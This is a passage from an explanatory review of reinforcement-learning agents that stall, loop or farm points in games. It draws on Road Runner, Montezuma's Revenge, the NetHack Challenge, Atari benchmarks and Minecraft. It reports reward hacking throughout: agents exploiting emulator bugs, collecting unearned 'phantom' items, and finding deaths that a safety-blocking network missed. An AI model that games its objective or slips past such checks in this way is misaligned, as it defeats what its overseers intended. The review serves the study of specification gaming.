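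Saunders and colleagues trained their Road Runner agents using the game's score as the reward and A3C, then a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They describe the exploit as already known, citing *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), but do not report how many runs ended in it.

Repeating Level 1 was the better choice only because the agents were still bad at Level 2, which takes a long time to master, so Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum. Repeating Level 1 also kept the agents from practicing Level 2, much as Pommerman agents that stop laying bombs never learn to use them. The discount factor of 0.99 may have contributed, because it gave the agents little reason to save their lives for a level they might play well only much later.

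For a separate experiment on safety, the researchers trained a second neural network to block actions that would kill the agent on Level 1. An early version worked for about 16 million frames, until the agent found a new way to die by moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the second network's training data, the death rate fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any blocking. The agent could still score more by repeating Level 1, so it had an incentive to find any death that the network failed to block.

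### A treasure room and 1,441 levels

In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player climbs ladders, dodges creatures and fetches keys in a pyramid of rooms. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* describes three levels of 24 rooms each. Each level ends in a treasure room, and leaving it starts the next level. The treasure room seems ideal for farming points, so an agent rewarded for its score might be expected to stay there.

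The game was very hard for learning agents until *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. The algorithm repeatedly picks a situation, restores its saved game state, and explores from there with random moves. If it finds a better route to a known situation, it replaces the old route. In a second phase, it trains a neural network to follow the best routes reliably, even when the game is slightly unpredictable.

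*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) later introduced a version that plays its way back to a situation instead of restoring it. Some of these agents got stuck in the treasure room because of an emulator fault, not because they preferred it to the next level. They had sacrificed lives on the way, and the fault prevented the next level from starting when they arrived with none left. The researchers avoided the fault by ending each episode at the first death.

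Agents trained with Go-Explore earned most of their points by completing levels repeatedly. When the researchers gave the algorithm some knowledge of the game, including the agent's position, room, level and keys, the average score in 2019 was 666,474, and the best run scored over 18 million points and completed 1,441 levels. In the 2020 paper, the average over ten training runs was 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Those games stopped after 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. When the researchers removed the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points in about 58 hours of play. They concluded that such agents can apparently reach any score given enough time.

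More than the score guided these agents. When the 2020 version chose where to explore next, it gave a situation one level behind the furthest level reached only a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have had. The results therefore do not show whether agents guided by the score alone would have continued to the next level.

In Pitfall, a game about finding treasure in a jungle, an agent cannot get a high score by collecting the same reward repeatedly, because there are only 32 rewards, scattered over 255 rooms. The maximum score is 112,000 points. Given knowledge of the game, Ecoffet and colleagues' algorithm discovered all 255 rooms while exploring, and the trained agents averaged 102,571 points, which requires travelling through a large part of the map. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues reported that earlier agents, trained on the same reward with ordinary learning algorithms, often lost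 points and found no treasure, so they learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

### Whether people with high scores do the same

Saunders and colleagues write that a human player would never get stuck in the Road Runner exploit. They did not test this, but it is plausible, because someone who can time a death precisely in Level 1 could probably learn Level 2 and score more there.

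People also seem to repeat parts of a game when it raises their score. The best 2019 run in Montezuma's Revenge earned about 12,500 points per level. At that rate, playing each of the three levels once would earn about 37,500 points. The human record is about 32 times that, so the record holder almost certainly played the same levels many times.

Some expert players of the arcade game Asteroids have also farmed points in a narrower sense. They left one rock on the screen and waited for flying saucers, which are worth far more points than the rocks, instead of clearing the screen and moving on. This shows that some people will give up progress for points when they want a high score, but not that people with high scores in Q*bert or Road Runner use the agents' loops.

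Rules for comparing agents with people can also affect how many points an agent can collect from a loop. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) recommended letting agents play without a time limit, so that researchers could compare their scores with human world records. In practice, it used a limit of 100 hours and stopped a game after five minutes without any reward, because emulator faults left some games running forever with no way to score. The five-minute rule also ends stalling, but an agent that keeps scoring in a loop could continue for all 100 hours and could beat a world record without reaching the later levels.

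### When the fault lies in the goal

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their agent to get a high score in Q*bert, and repeating the cycle with the enemy was a legitimate way to get one. If they had wanted an agent that completes levels, the score would have been the wrong goal to give it.

The stated goal of the StarCraft benchmark was instead to win battles, and points for damage were only a training aid. If the agents lost a battle because they were farming shields, they did badly by the researchers' own measure, but if they farmed and still won in time, the win rate didn't reflect what Samvelyan disliked about their play. The Road Runner agents may have done badly even by the score, since they would probably have earned more after learning Level 2.

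Dharna and colleagues are reluctant to blame the reward's designers. They argue that experienced researchers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, and they recommend distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. Their collection includes agents that stayed on NetHack's early levels to kill monsters, and a Pokémon Red agent that watched animated flowers because it earned a reward for new images. Designers could hardly have foreseen every such case, which is a reason to watch what agents do during training, as the StarCraft researchers eventually did, and to change the objective or the game when agents exploit a loophole.

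Montezuma's Revenge is harder to judge because the agents were making progress by the game's own standard. Completing 1,441 levels is impressive if the goal is to get as far as possible. It is less impressive as exploration, because the game has only 72 different rooms, and an agent that has explored all three distinct levels gains only points from the other 1,438.

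## Competitions, benchmarks and collections: how common the behaviour is

Competitions and benchmarks show how often agents stall or farm points better than single cases do, because they also include agents that behaved normally. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, at least two of the eight top-ranked entries stayed mostly on the first level of the dungeon. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports that in five of 61 Atari games, an agent spent its training repeatedly collecting points from a small source. Both figures are minimums, since neither project set out to count degenerate play.

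### NetHack and its score

NetHack is a turn-based game from the 1980s, set in a dungeon with about 50 randomly generated levels. To win, which players call ascending, a character has to bring the Amulet of Yendor back to the surface. Characters who die stay dead, and the next game starts in a new dungeon. Difficulty also depends on the character's role. Valkyries and Samurai are strong fighters, while Tourists and Healers tend to die early.

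NetHack's score rewards killing monsters, identifying objects, eating, collecting gold and items, and ascending, which wins the game. The score is a reasonable but loose guide to skill. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports an average score of 6.98 million across 20,000 games won by people. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately try to win with a low score. Players can also gain points without getting closer to the amulet, by killing monsters that appear near the entrance.

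### What the 2021 competition rewarded

The competition ran for 144 days and had 483 entrants, who could either train an agent or write its rules by hand. The organisers ranked the entries by the number of games won, then by median score, then by mean score. No agent came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

Ranking agents by median score favours caution. Suppose one agent stays near the entrance and scores 3,000 in every game, while another explores and scores 1,000 in 60% of its games and 50,000 in the rest. The explorer has a mean of 20,600 but a median of 1,000, so the cautious agent ranks higher. The organisers also made every agent play all the roles in turn, which gave teams a strong reason to protect their weakest characters.

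Some teams deliberately confined their agents to the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. Hambro and colleagues note that the entries ranked first and third among those that used neural networks rarely left the first level. Their characters could still reach other levels by accident, for example by falling through a hole.

Two of the top eight entries in the final round also appear to have taken advantage of the median by ending games early after reaching a certain score. Once a game's score is well above the median, additional points do not help, and playing on uses up time. Each submission had a day to play 4,096 games. The two entries quit 44% and 46% of their games, although the overall winner also quit 34% of its own.

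This is a different kind of evidence from the boat race, because the camping was intentional. The best neural entry, for example, used a trained network only for fighting and left exploration to hand-written rules. The case therefore shows people exploiting a proxy objective, not a learning algorithm discovering that camping raises the score. The incentive was the same, though. Hambro and colleagues conclude that many teams gave up progress deeper into the dungeon to raise their scores, and suggest that future competitions might count achievements instead.

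The top three places in the competition went to agents made entirely of hand-written rules. The winner, which did not camp, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. About 1 in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000, and a similar share reached the tenth dungeon level. Staying near the entrance may therefore have suited agents too weak to survive further down, much as hiding suits a beginner in the earlier calculation.

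Camping is also risky in NetHack because characters that do not explore can run out of food. Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths among characters that had fainted from hunger. Camping cannot be the only explanation, since the winning team's agent followed a rule to pray for food only once it was already fainting.

### Measuring progress instead of points

Later researchers replaced the score with a measure based on how people's games turned out. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a set of six game environments for testing language models, used records of human NetHack games to estimate the chance of winning after reaching a given dungeon level. They did the same for experience levels, which a character gains mainly by fighting. The starting level counts as 0% and ascending as 100%, and an agent's progress is the higher of its two percentages:

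progress = max(p_dungeon, p_experience).

The *BALROG* summary by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists dungeon levels from 1 to 50 and experience levels from 1 to 30.

An agent that picks up gold on the first level makes no progress by this measure, however many points it collects. But the measure is still a proxy. Because it takes the higher percentage, an agent can raise it without descending, by killing monsters near the entrance until it gains experience levels. An agent can also raise it by running down the stairs with a weak character. People who reach the tenth level have usually built up a character that can survive there, so their chance of winning is a poor estimate of the chance for an agent that is about to die. These tricks matter less if researchers use the measure only for testing, because then no agent trains to exploit it.

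*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains its agents mainly in a version of NetHack that rewards score, but uses the BALROG measure as its main indicator of humanlike progress. Reporting both score and progress can expose point farming, since a farming agent's score would rise while its progress stayed flat. The paper also notes that progress in NetHack is not always linear, because a player may go back up or enter a side branch such as the Gnomish Mines. An agent that returns to an earlier level is therefore not necessarily stalling.

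In 2024, the best language model that Paglieri and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged only 1.5% progress. Several generations of stronger models have followed, so this figure is now mainly historical, but in 2026 Dharna and colleagues still considered victories too rare to train on.

### Atari games that never end

In some Atari games, a good agent never loses, so its score depends mostly on when the researchers stop the game. By 2019, many papers used a limit of 30 minutes of play, and others used five. An agent that never dies in Atlantis or Enduro scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five, without playing any better. The 30-minute limit also hid differences between algorithms. Three of them had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survived until time ran out.

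*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* therefore proposed the 100-hour limit and the five-minute rule described in the previous section. The paper tested them with the Rainbow-IQN algorithm, which learned each game from 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. In Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, its agents were still gaining points when they reached the 100-hour limit.

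Playing forever isn't necessarily degenerate. Asteroids has no final level, so a player who keeps shooting and surviving is playing it as intended. Several different problems can trigger the five-minute rule. An emulator fault sometimes froze BattleZone, and more than 20 hours of random button presses neither scored a point nor ended the game. In Breakout, an agent has to press a button to start, and it may wait a long time because it hasn't learned to do so. An agent that refuses to serve in Tennis behaves much the same way, but waiting keeps it from losing points.

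In Asterix, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million. Agents that played almost perfectly therefore ended with scores anywhere between zero and a million, and a weaker agent could appear better.

### When doing nothing scores best

Pitfall and Tennis take away points for failure, and agents that act at random lose far more than they gain. In Pitfall, random play averages −265 points. Rainbow-IQN averaged 0 after 10 million frames of training and −21 after 200 million, which is what an agent would score if it mostly stood still. In Tennis, random play averages −23.9, and Rainbow-IQN ended at −0.03.

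Ending these games sooner does not discourage waiting. An agent that waits scores 0 whenever the game ends, which is still better than −265. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* points out that agents learned to do nothing with or without a time limit.

In both games, good play still scores higher than doing nothing, as the high Pitfall scores of Ecoffet and colleagues showed. But a beginner has to get through a long period of losses before finding that out.

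### How often a score reward worked

But rewarding agents for points also has a long record of success. Researchers usually compare Atari agents with a human tester, whom *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* calls a beginner. The paper lists a beginner's score for 56 games, and the agent Rainbow-IQN beat it in at least 37, about two-thirds of them. In Pong, Rainbow-IQN averaged 20.35 out of a possible 21. The aim of Pong is to win points, so an agent cannot raise its score without playing better.

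However, beating the beginner does not guarantee good play. The paper reports loops in five games: Bank Heist, Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent collected the same one repeatedly until time ran out. In Kangaroo, the agent scored easily on the first level and never tried to reach the next.

The table compares agents' scores with human scores in three of these games and in the two where agents did nothing. The percentages are scaled so that random play is 0% and the human score is 100%.

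| Game | Random play | Beginner | Rainbow-IQN | Human record | Agent on beginner scale | Agent on record scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 54 | 3,035 | 9,567 | 1,424,600 | 319% | 0.7% |
| Krull | 1,567 | 2,666 | 9,410 | 104,100 | 714% | 7.6% |
| Tutankham | 16 | 168 | 288 | 5,384 | 179% | 5.1% |
| Tennis | −23.9 | −8.3 | −0.03 | not listed | 153% | – |
| Pitfall | −265 | 6,464 | −21 | 114,000 | 4% | 0.2% |

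In Tennis, an agent that never serves counts as better than human because the human beginner lost points by playing. The three loop games also count as successes when compared with the beginner, even though the agent's score in each was less than 8% of the way from random play to the human record. Without these four games, the tally falls from at least 37 to at least 33. The paper also tested an older algorithm, Rainbow, and does not specify which algorithm produced each loop, so some scores in the table may come from agents that did not loop.

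Five of the 61 games (about 8%) had loops. Adding Pitfall and Tennis brings the share to 11%. Other games may have had loops that nobody noticed, and most games had only one training run per algorithm. The figures come from two closely related algorithms and may not hold for others.

These agents also trained on an altered version of the score. The algorithms limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which shrank any large bonus for finishing a level and probably made some of the loops more attractive. In Bowling, this meant that knocking pins down a few at a time earned more than a strike, because it produced more separate rewards. Rainbow-IQN averaged 30 points there, compared with 161 for the beginner and 23 for random play. Because such failures can result from researchers altering the score, they are not good evidence against the score itself.

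Rainbow-IQN beat the human record in only 4 of 58 games, and its median result was about 3% of the way from random play to the record. It could play three of those four games forever. With a five-minute limit, it would not have beaten any record.

Later algorithms did much better. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) compares four of them on the same scale, and the best median was about 51%. In Bowling, they scored between 191 and 247, well above the beginner. In Bank Heist, none got more than 4.5% of the way to the record, although it is impossible to tell from a low score alone whether an agent was looping.

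A score reward is often good enough in arcade games, whose designers placed the points where skilled players would find them. It works best when scoring points is the aim, as in Pong, and less reliably when points only mark progress toward another goal. These results are much weaker evidence about open-ended games, since nearly all the Atari games have a narrow aim that the score was designed to reflect.

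### Three collections of anecdotes

Several researchers have gathered examples of agents that satisfied an objective in unintended ways. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. The examples come from many kinds of tasks. Of the four real cases they describe in detail, only the boat race is a video game. The others involve a robot arm stacking Lego, a simulated hand appearing to grasp an object and a simulated walker sliding along the ground.

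Lehman and colleagues published another collection in 2020. Dharna and colleagues describe its stories as coming from artificial life and evolutionary computation, where programs improve through repeated variation and selection. Researchers had mostly shared these stories informally before then.

Dharna and colleagues present their collection as a sequel that covers more of machine learning. It contains 26 anecdotes representing the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources, sometimes with details added by the people involved. The collection mostly leaves out demonstrations that researchers staged to see whether a model would deceive or blackmail someone. Some of the 26 anecdotes are successes, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo.

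At least three of the cases in the collection involve game points: the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover, the boat in the lagoon and the NetHack agents that stayed on early levels. Others involve games but different objectives, such as the NetHack agent that made itself hallucinate. The collection doesn't record how many agents were trained on points and behaved as intended, so three out of 26 is not an estimate of how often score rewards fail.

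Collections also over-represent behaviour that makes a good story. A boat that is on fire and still beating human scores is much more likely to be included than an agent standing in a corner, which looks like an ordinary failure that most researchers would fix without telling anyone. Suppose point farming occurs in 5% of training runs and stalling in 20%, and researchers report one in ten cases of farming but only one in a hundred cases of stalling. For every 1,000 runs, a collection would gain five cases of farming and two of stalling, although stalling was four times as common.

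The three collections are also not independent. Krakovna and Lehman both co-wrote the 2026 collection, and the boat race appears both there and in Krakovna's earlier post. Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming common, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace. Their examples are varied enough to show that the problem is not confined to one algorithm or one kind of task. But to estimate how often it occurs, researchers would have to choose the games and the number of training runs in advance, define stalling and farming before looking at the results, and report every run.

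## Comparisons that change the clock, the rules or the reward

Several studies come closer to showing why agents stall or loop, because the researchers kept the learning algorithm the same and changed one thing, such as the reward, the episode length or the agent's initial skills. Most of these changes stopped the unwanted behaviour, but some agents then found another loophole, and others stayed active without playing well.

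### Four games designed to mislead

In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a reinforcement learning method widely used at the time, on four small games whose rewards lead away from the best strategy. They trained five agents per game, each from a different random starting point and for 5 million frames. For comparison, they ran six planning programs, which could simulate the game and had 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

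| Game | A2C's average score | Best planner's average score | Planners that beat A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, small | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 of 6 |
| DeceptiCoins, medium | 3.79 | 4.0 | 1 of 6 |
| DeceptiCoins, large | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1 of 6 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.1 | 1 of 6 |
| Flower | 228.9 | 605.0 | 5 of 6 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.8 | 6 of 6 |

In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between two paths to the exit and cannot turn back. Both paths have gold coins, but the farther one has more. The three levels offer the same choice at increasing sizes. The agents learned to take the farther path in the two smaller levels, though learning took several times as long in the second. In the largest level, they settled for the nearer path. An agent that starts by moving at random will usually enter the nearer path, and it reaches the farther one less often as the levels get larger.

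In Flower, seeds are worth nothing at first and grow into flowers worth up to 10 points. A new seed starts growing once the agent leaves the spot. The agents found a circuit past all the flowers, and their scores rose. Then they got faster and reached the seeds before they had grown, and their scores fell. If, for example, a flower is worth nothing for 10 steps and then gains a point per step up to 10, a 20-step lap collects 10 points per flower, or 0.5 per step, while a 12-step lap collects only 2, or 0.17 per step. The agents had scored more earlier in training, so their fast circuit was not the best policy even under their own reward.

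In Invest, the agent can give points to three bankers, who disappear and later pay back more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90. Red is the most profitable, at about 0.13 points per step, compared with 0.07 for green and 0.06 for blue. Early in training, the agents invested with all three by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate loss of points. They stopped investing with blue first, then red and finally green, and their scores dropped.

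The agents eventually went back to the green banker. After investing, all five ran to a far corner, waited there until the banker returned, and ran back to invest again. The walk took about as long as the banker's absence, so the agents had apparently learned that investing and then touching the corner produced the reward. Waiting next to the banker would have been quicker. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to pigeons that B. F. Skinner described in 1948, which developed elaborate movements when a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did.

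WaferThinMints punishes both greed and hiding. Each mint earns a point, but the tenth kills the agent and loses it 20 points. A waiter keeps putting down mints at random, which can trap the agent, so the agent does best by eating few mints until near the end. The A2C agents rushed to the room with the first mints, ate them and mostly stayed there until new mints boxed them in. Their average score implies that they died in more than half of their games. They were still learning when training stopped, so longer training might have helped.

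These agents mostly failed to find policies that would have earned more of the same reward. The games are small, and their designers built the traps into them, so the results are weak evidence of how often such traps occur in ordinary games. Bontrager and colleagues noted in 2019 that newer versions of the algorithms might solve these games.

### Larger networks and longer training

A more capable agent should be less likely to get stuck but may also be better at exploiting a flawed reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks and judged the agents by a separate "true" reward that was not used in training.

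In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, all simulations of road traffic or of the response to COVID-19, the drop came suddenly once the network reached a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true aim was short journeys. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, but larger ones parked them on the ramp. This kept the many cars already on the highway moving fast but left the passengers in the parked cars stuck.

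The only video game in the study was Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving longer and shooting less, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks generally steered better, shot less and survived longer. They also scored more, because the game gives points for passing checkpoints. A survival reward worked here because the plane normally keeps moving, so an agent that stays alive also makes progress.

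Some agents, however, triggered a bug that stopped the plane at the beginning of the level while the game kept running. This let them wait safely, which the game's rules normally prevented, and earn the survival reward without moving. Pan and colleagues do not say how many agents did this or how large their networks were.

Another Riverraid experiment varied the length of training. The true reward was for surviving and flying smoothly, but the training reward gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the true reward fell while the training reward continued to rise. The study's main tally lists this reward as harmless because the tally is based on network size, so varying only one kind of ability can miss a problem.

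Pan and colleagues also checked whether their flawed rewards were poor proxies for the true rewards. In most cases, the two had a strong positive correlation near the start of training and a weaker but still strong one at the end, so a strong correlation did not prevent reward hacking.

### Resetting a puzzle game after 100 steps

In the mobile game Lily's Garden, the player taps groups of matching pieces to clear them from a board, and has to collect certain pieces within a limited number of moves. Kristensen and Burelli (2020), in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, trained an agent to test its levels. The agent earned 0.05 for each required piece and 1 for completing the level, and lost 0.1 at every step. A typical level with 50 pieces and 25 moves would therefore earn

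50 × 0.05 − 25 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.

Tapping a square that could not be cleared carried a penalty and left the board unchanged. After about 400,000 steps, one agent started repeating the same invalid move, and its reward collapsed. Each repeat brought another penalty, so this cannot have been the best policy, though it may look like stalling. Because the board never changed, the agent filled its training data with identical examples of the bad move and had nothing to learn a better one from. Encouraging more random moves let training run longer but did not prevent the loop.

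Kristensen and Burelli then reset the game after 100 steps, about twice as many as a level usually takes. The algorithm collected 256 steps between updates, so every update now included play from a newly started game. After this change, the agents no longer got stuck repeating one move, although one version failed for another reason.

In that version, the researchers blocked all invalid moves. Rewards rose quickly, but after about 1.5 million steps the network gave all its probability to a blocked move, which left it with nothing to choose, and training broke down. Showing the agent which moves were valid, without blocking the others, worked much better. That agent took about 0.5 million steps to reach a reward level that had taken 4 million without the information.

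Resetting the game got the agents moving again, and most of their moves were valid, but their completion rates remained low. Kristensen and Burelli suspect the reward design was the cause, because the penalty for invalid moves was large compared with the reward for collecting a piece. The agents learned to avoid mistakes first and needed much more training to learn to pursue the level's goals.

A reset can break a loop that an agent is stuck in because it failed to learn. It helps less when waiting scores better than acting, as it does for beginners in Pitfall.

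### How game rules discourage waiting

Game designers also have to stop human players from stalling. Their rules usually penalize waiting or make it impossible, but agents have often managed to wait anyway.

| Rule | Example | Effect on a player who waits | What some agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | NetHack | The character eventually starves | Stayed near the entrance despite the risk |
| Time limit | Super Mario Bros. | Mario loses a life | Jumped against a wall until time ran out |
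| Constant movement | Riverraid | The plane flies on | Stopped the plane with a bug |
| Boundary | Hide-and-seek | Hiders cannot run away forever | Pushed the seekers' ramps out through the wall |

In Super Mario Bros., a player who runs out of time loses a life, which gives a person a good reason to hurry. The time limit had little effect on Murphy's program, because its objective did not include lives. A rule against waiting influences an agent only if breaking the rule lowers the agent's reward and the agent plans far enough ahead to take that loss into account.

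The hide-and-seek boundary is the clearest example of researchers changing a rule after seeing what agents did. According to Dharna and colleagues, the play area originally had no edges. OpenAI's researchers enclosed it and added the penalty mentioned earlier to stop hiders from fleeing forever behind a movable wall.

Both sides developed more complex tactics with shelters and ramps, but they also discovered faults in the simulated physics. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle so that it passed through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach.

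Board games also have rules against stalling. In Stratego, two players with 40 hidden pieces each try to capture the other's flag, and a game often lasts hundreds of moves. The official rules limit how often a player may move a piece back and forth between the same two squares, and forbid chasing an opponent's piece endlessly. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, an agent that learned by playing against itself. It drew 1.8% of its 800 games against one computer opponent and none against seven others, and it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people. DeepNash did not depend on stalling, but these results do not isolate the effect of the rules.

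DeepNash also shows why a rule against inactivity should not be too broad. In one match, it had lost two strong pieces and moved only two of its remaining pieces. It still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, because it had identified many of its opponent's best pieces while revealing none of its own, and it went on to win. In another match, it passed up a capture, probably to keep a strong piece hidden. A penalty for moving too few pieces or for declining to attack would have discouraged good play in both cases.

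### Idleness learned from people

An agent can also stall when it has no reward. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to imitate people playing Minecraft, using about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so another network, trained on about 2,000 hours of play with recorded key presses, predicted them from the images.

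People press no key and leave the mouse still in about 35% of frames, for example while waiting for something in the game to finish or fetching a drink. Early versions of the network trained to imitate them were idle far more often, in many cases over 95% of the time. Doing nothing usually leaves the screen unchanged, so after pausing, the network is probably in a situation where the people it imitates mostly stayed idle.

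When Baker and colleagues removed idle frames from the training data, the agents crafted more of every kind of item the researchers measured. Removing only pauses of three frames or longer worked slightly better than removing every idle frame. Short pauses may be a useful part of play, as when a player releases one key before pressing another.

The network also idled far more when it decided on each key separately, even though the filtered data contained no idle frames. If half the players in some situation press one key and the other half press a different one, a network that decides on each key independently, with a 50% chance of pressing it, will press neither a quarter of the time. Choosing among whole combinations of keys largely avoids this.

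### Rewards for items the agent never made

Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train agents to obtain a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes of starting a new Minecraft world. The task requires a long chain of steps, from chopping wood and making simple tools to smelting iron and mining diamonds. The agents earned a reward for each item in the chain, with smaller rewards for items needed in bulk and larger ones for items near the end. Training lasted about 1.3 million episodes.

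The researchers kept this reward the same and varied the network the agent started with. An agent that started from a random network earned almost nothing and never learned to collect wood reliably. One that started from the network trained on all the videos earned about 13 and got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces. The most successful agent started from a version of that network trained further on videos of the first few minutes of play. It earned about 25, and made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same task made an iron pickaxe less often, in 57% of episodes, but a diamond pickaxe more often, in 12%.

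Dharna and colleagues later described a loophole in this reward, which they call phantom crafting. If a player clicks an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item can appear in the inventory without the player having made it. The game does not count the item as crafted and the player cannot use it, but the reward function rewarded it anyway. An agent could therefore collect the reward for a crafting table, which is needed to make most tools, without having a table on which to make a pickaxe.

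The agent that started from the early-game network avoided this trap. Its makers attribute this to its having seen people craft basic items correctly many times, which made it more likely to craft real ones. Once an agent can use a real table to earn further rewards, settling for a phantom one means missing them. A beginner that never gets that far loses nothing by taking the shortcut, and the same is true of the beginner that hides from enemies.

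The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it as a hypothesis, and the accounts are hard to reconcile. Dharna and colleagues report that phantom crafting was probably the main reason the agent trained from the general network failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. Yet in the 2022 results, that agent mined iron ore, which in Minecraft requires a stone pickaxe. Baker and colleagues blamed its later failure on how rarely the starting network smelted iron. Each result also comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the gap between 13 and 25.

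Training could erase the agent's starting skills before they became useful, so the researchers normally penalised it for moving too far from its starting policy. Without that penalty, even the agent that started from the early-game network obtained only wood, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It probably lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe while it was still improving at chopping trees.

With the penalty, the most successful agent learned efficient ways to mine, explored caves and went back to crafting tables it had placed. This is much richer play than standing still or collecting phantom items, but all of it helped the agent get the pickaxe. Before it received any rewards, the general network made dyes from flowers, hunted animals, searched villages and ate berries, although it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for skilled players. The pickaxe reward doesn't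 measure whether an agent kept up these other activities, since dyes and berries earned nothing.

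## Objectives built on novelty, predictability or judged progress

The pickaxe reward covered a fixed list of items. Some researchers have tried objectives that need no such list, rewarding agents for finding something new, for keeping their surroundings predictable, or for doing what a person or a language model judged to be progress. Agents trained in these ways have played actively without seeing the score, but these rewards have loopholes too.

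### Novelty instead of points

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without giving them the score. The reward came from a second neural network that tried to predict what the agent would see next. The worse the prediction, the larger the reward:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current screen, a is the action and x′ is the next screen. The function φ condenses a screen into a short list of numbers, and f is the network's prediction of that list. The network keeps learning while the agent plays, so the reward for a scene shrinks as the agent revisits it.

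Predicting every pixel worked badly in all the environments where the researchers compared methods. A network with fixed random weights worked well as φ, and so did one that learned to infer the agent's action from two successive screens, so that it mainly captured what the agent could control. The second idea came from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), in which an agent crossed much of the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward.

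With the second method, curiosity-driven agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score. In others, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse than random play.

Breakout shows how novelty can lead to points. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and the next screen harder to predict, so hitting bricks brought the agent novelty as well as points. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and score often go together because designers arrange games to guide players onward. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

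In two-player Pong, one curiosity-driven agent controlled both paddles. Its rallies grew so long that they reached a limit of the emulator, which started changing the background colours at random and stopped responding. If the aim of Pong is to win points, the agent was stalling, though this took skill because both paddles had to keep reaching the ball.

### Why a curious agent avoids death

If death ends the episode, a curious agent might stay alive simply to keep collecting reward, because its reward is a squared prediction error, which is never negative. A survival reward creates the same kind of incentive, and Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. To rule out this effect, they hid the ends of episodes from the learning algorithm, which then treated death like any other change of scene.

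The agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen often enough to predict well. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in new territory and 0.1 per step in the familiar opening, which takes 100 steps to cross, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Continuing through new territory is worth 100, while starting again is worth about 43. Dying therefore lowers the agent's discounted return by about 57, even though the reward includes no explicit penalty for death.

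The same calculation can favour dying. If the agent is stuck somewhere that yields only 0.05 per step, staying there is worth 5, and starting again is worth much more. This also gives a curious agent little reason to hide, because a safe corner soon stops being novel. Under a survival reward, the same corner would be worth as much on the thousandth step as on the first.

### The noisy-TV problem

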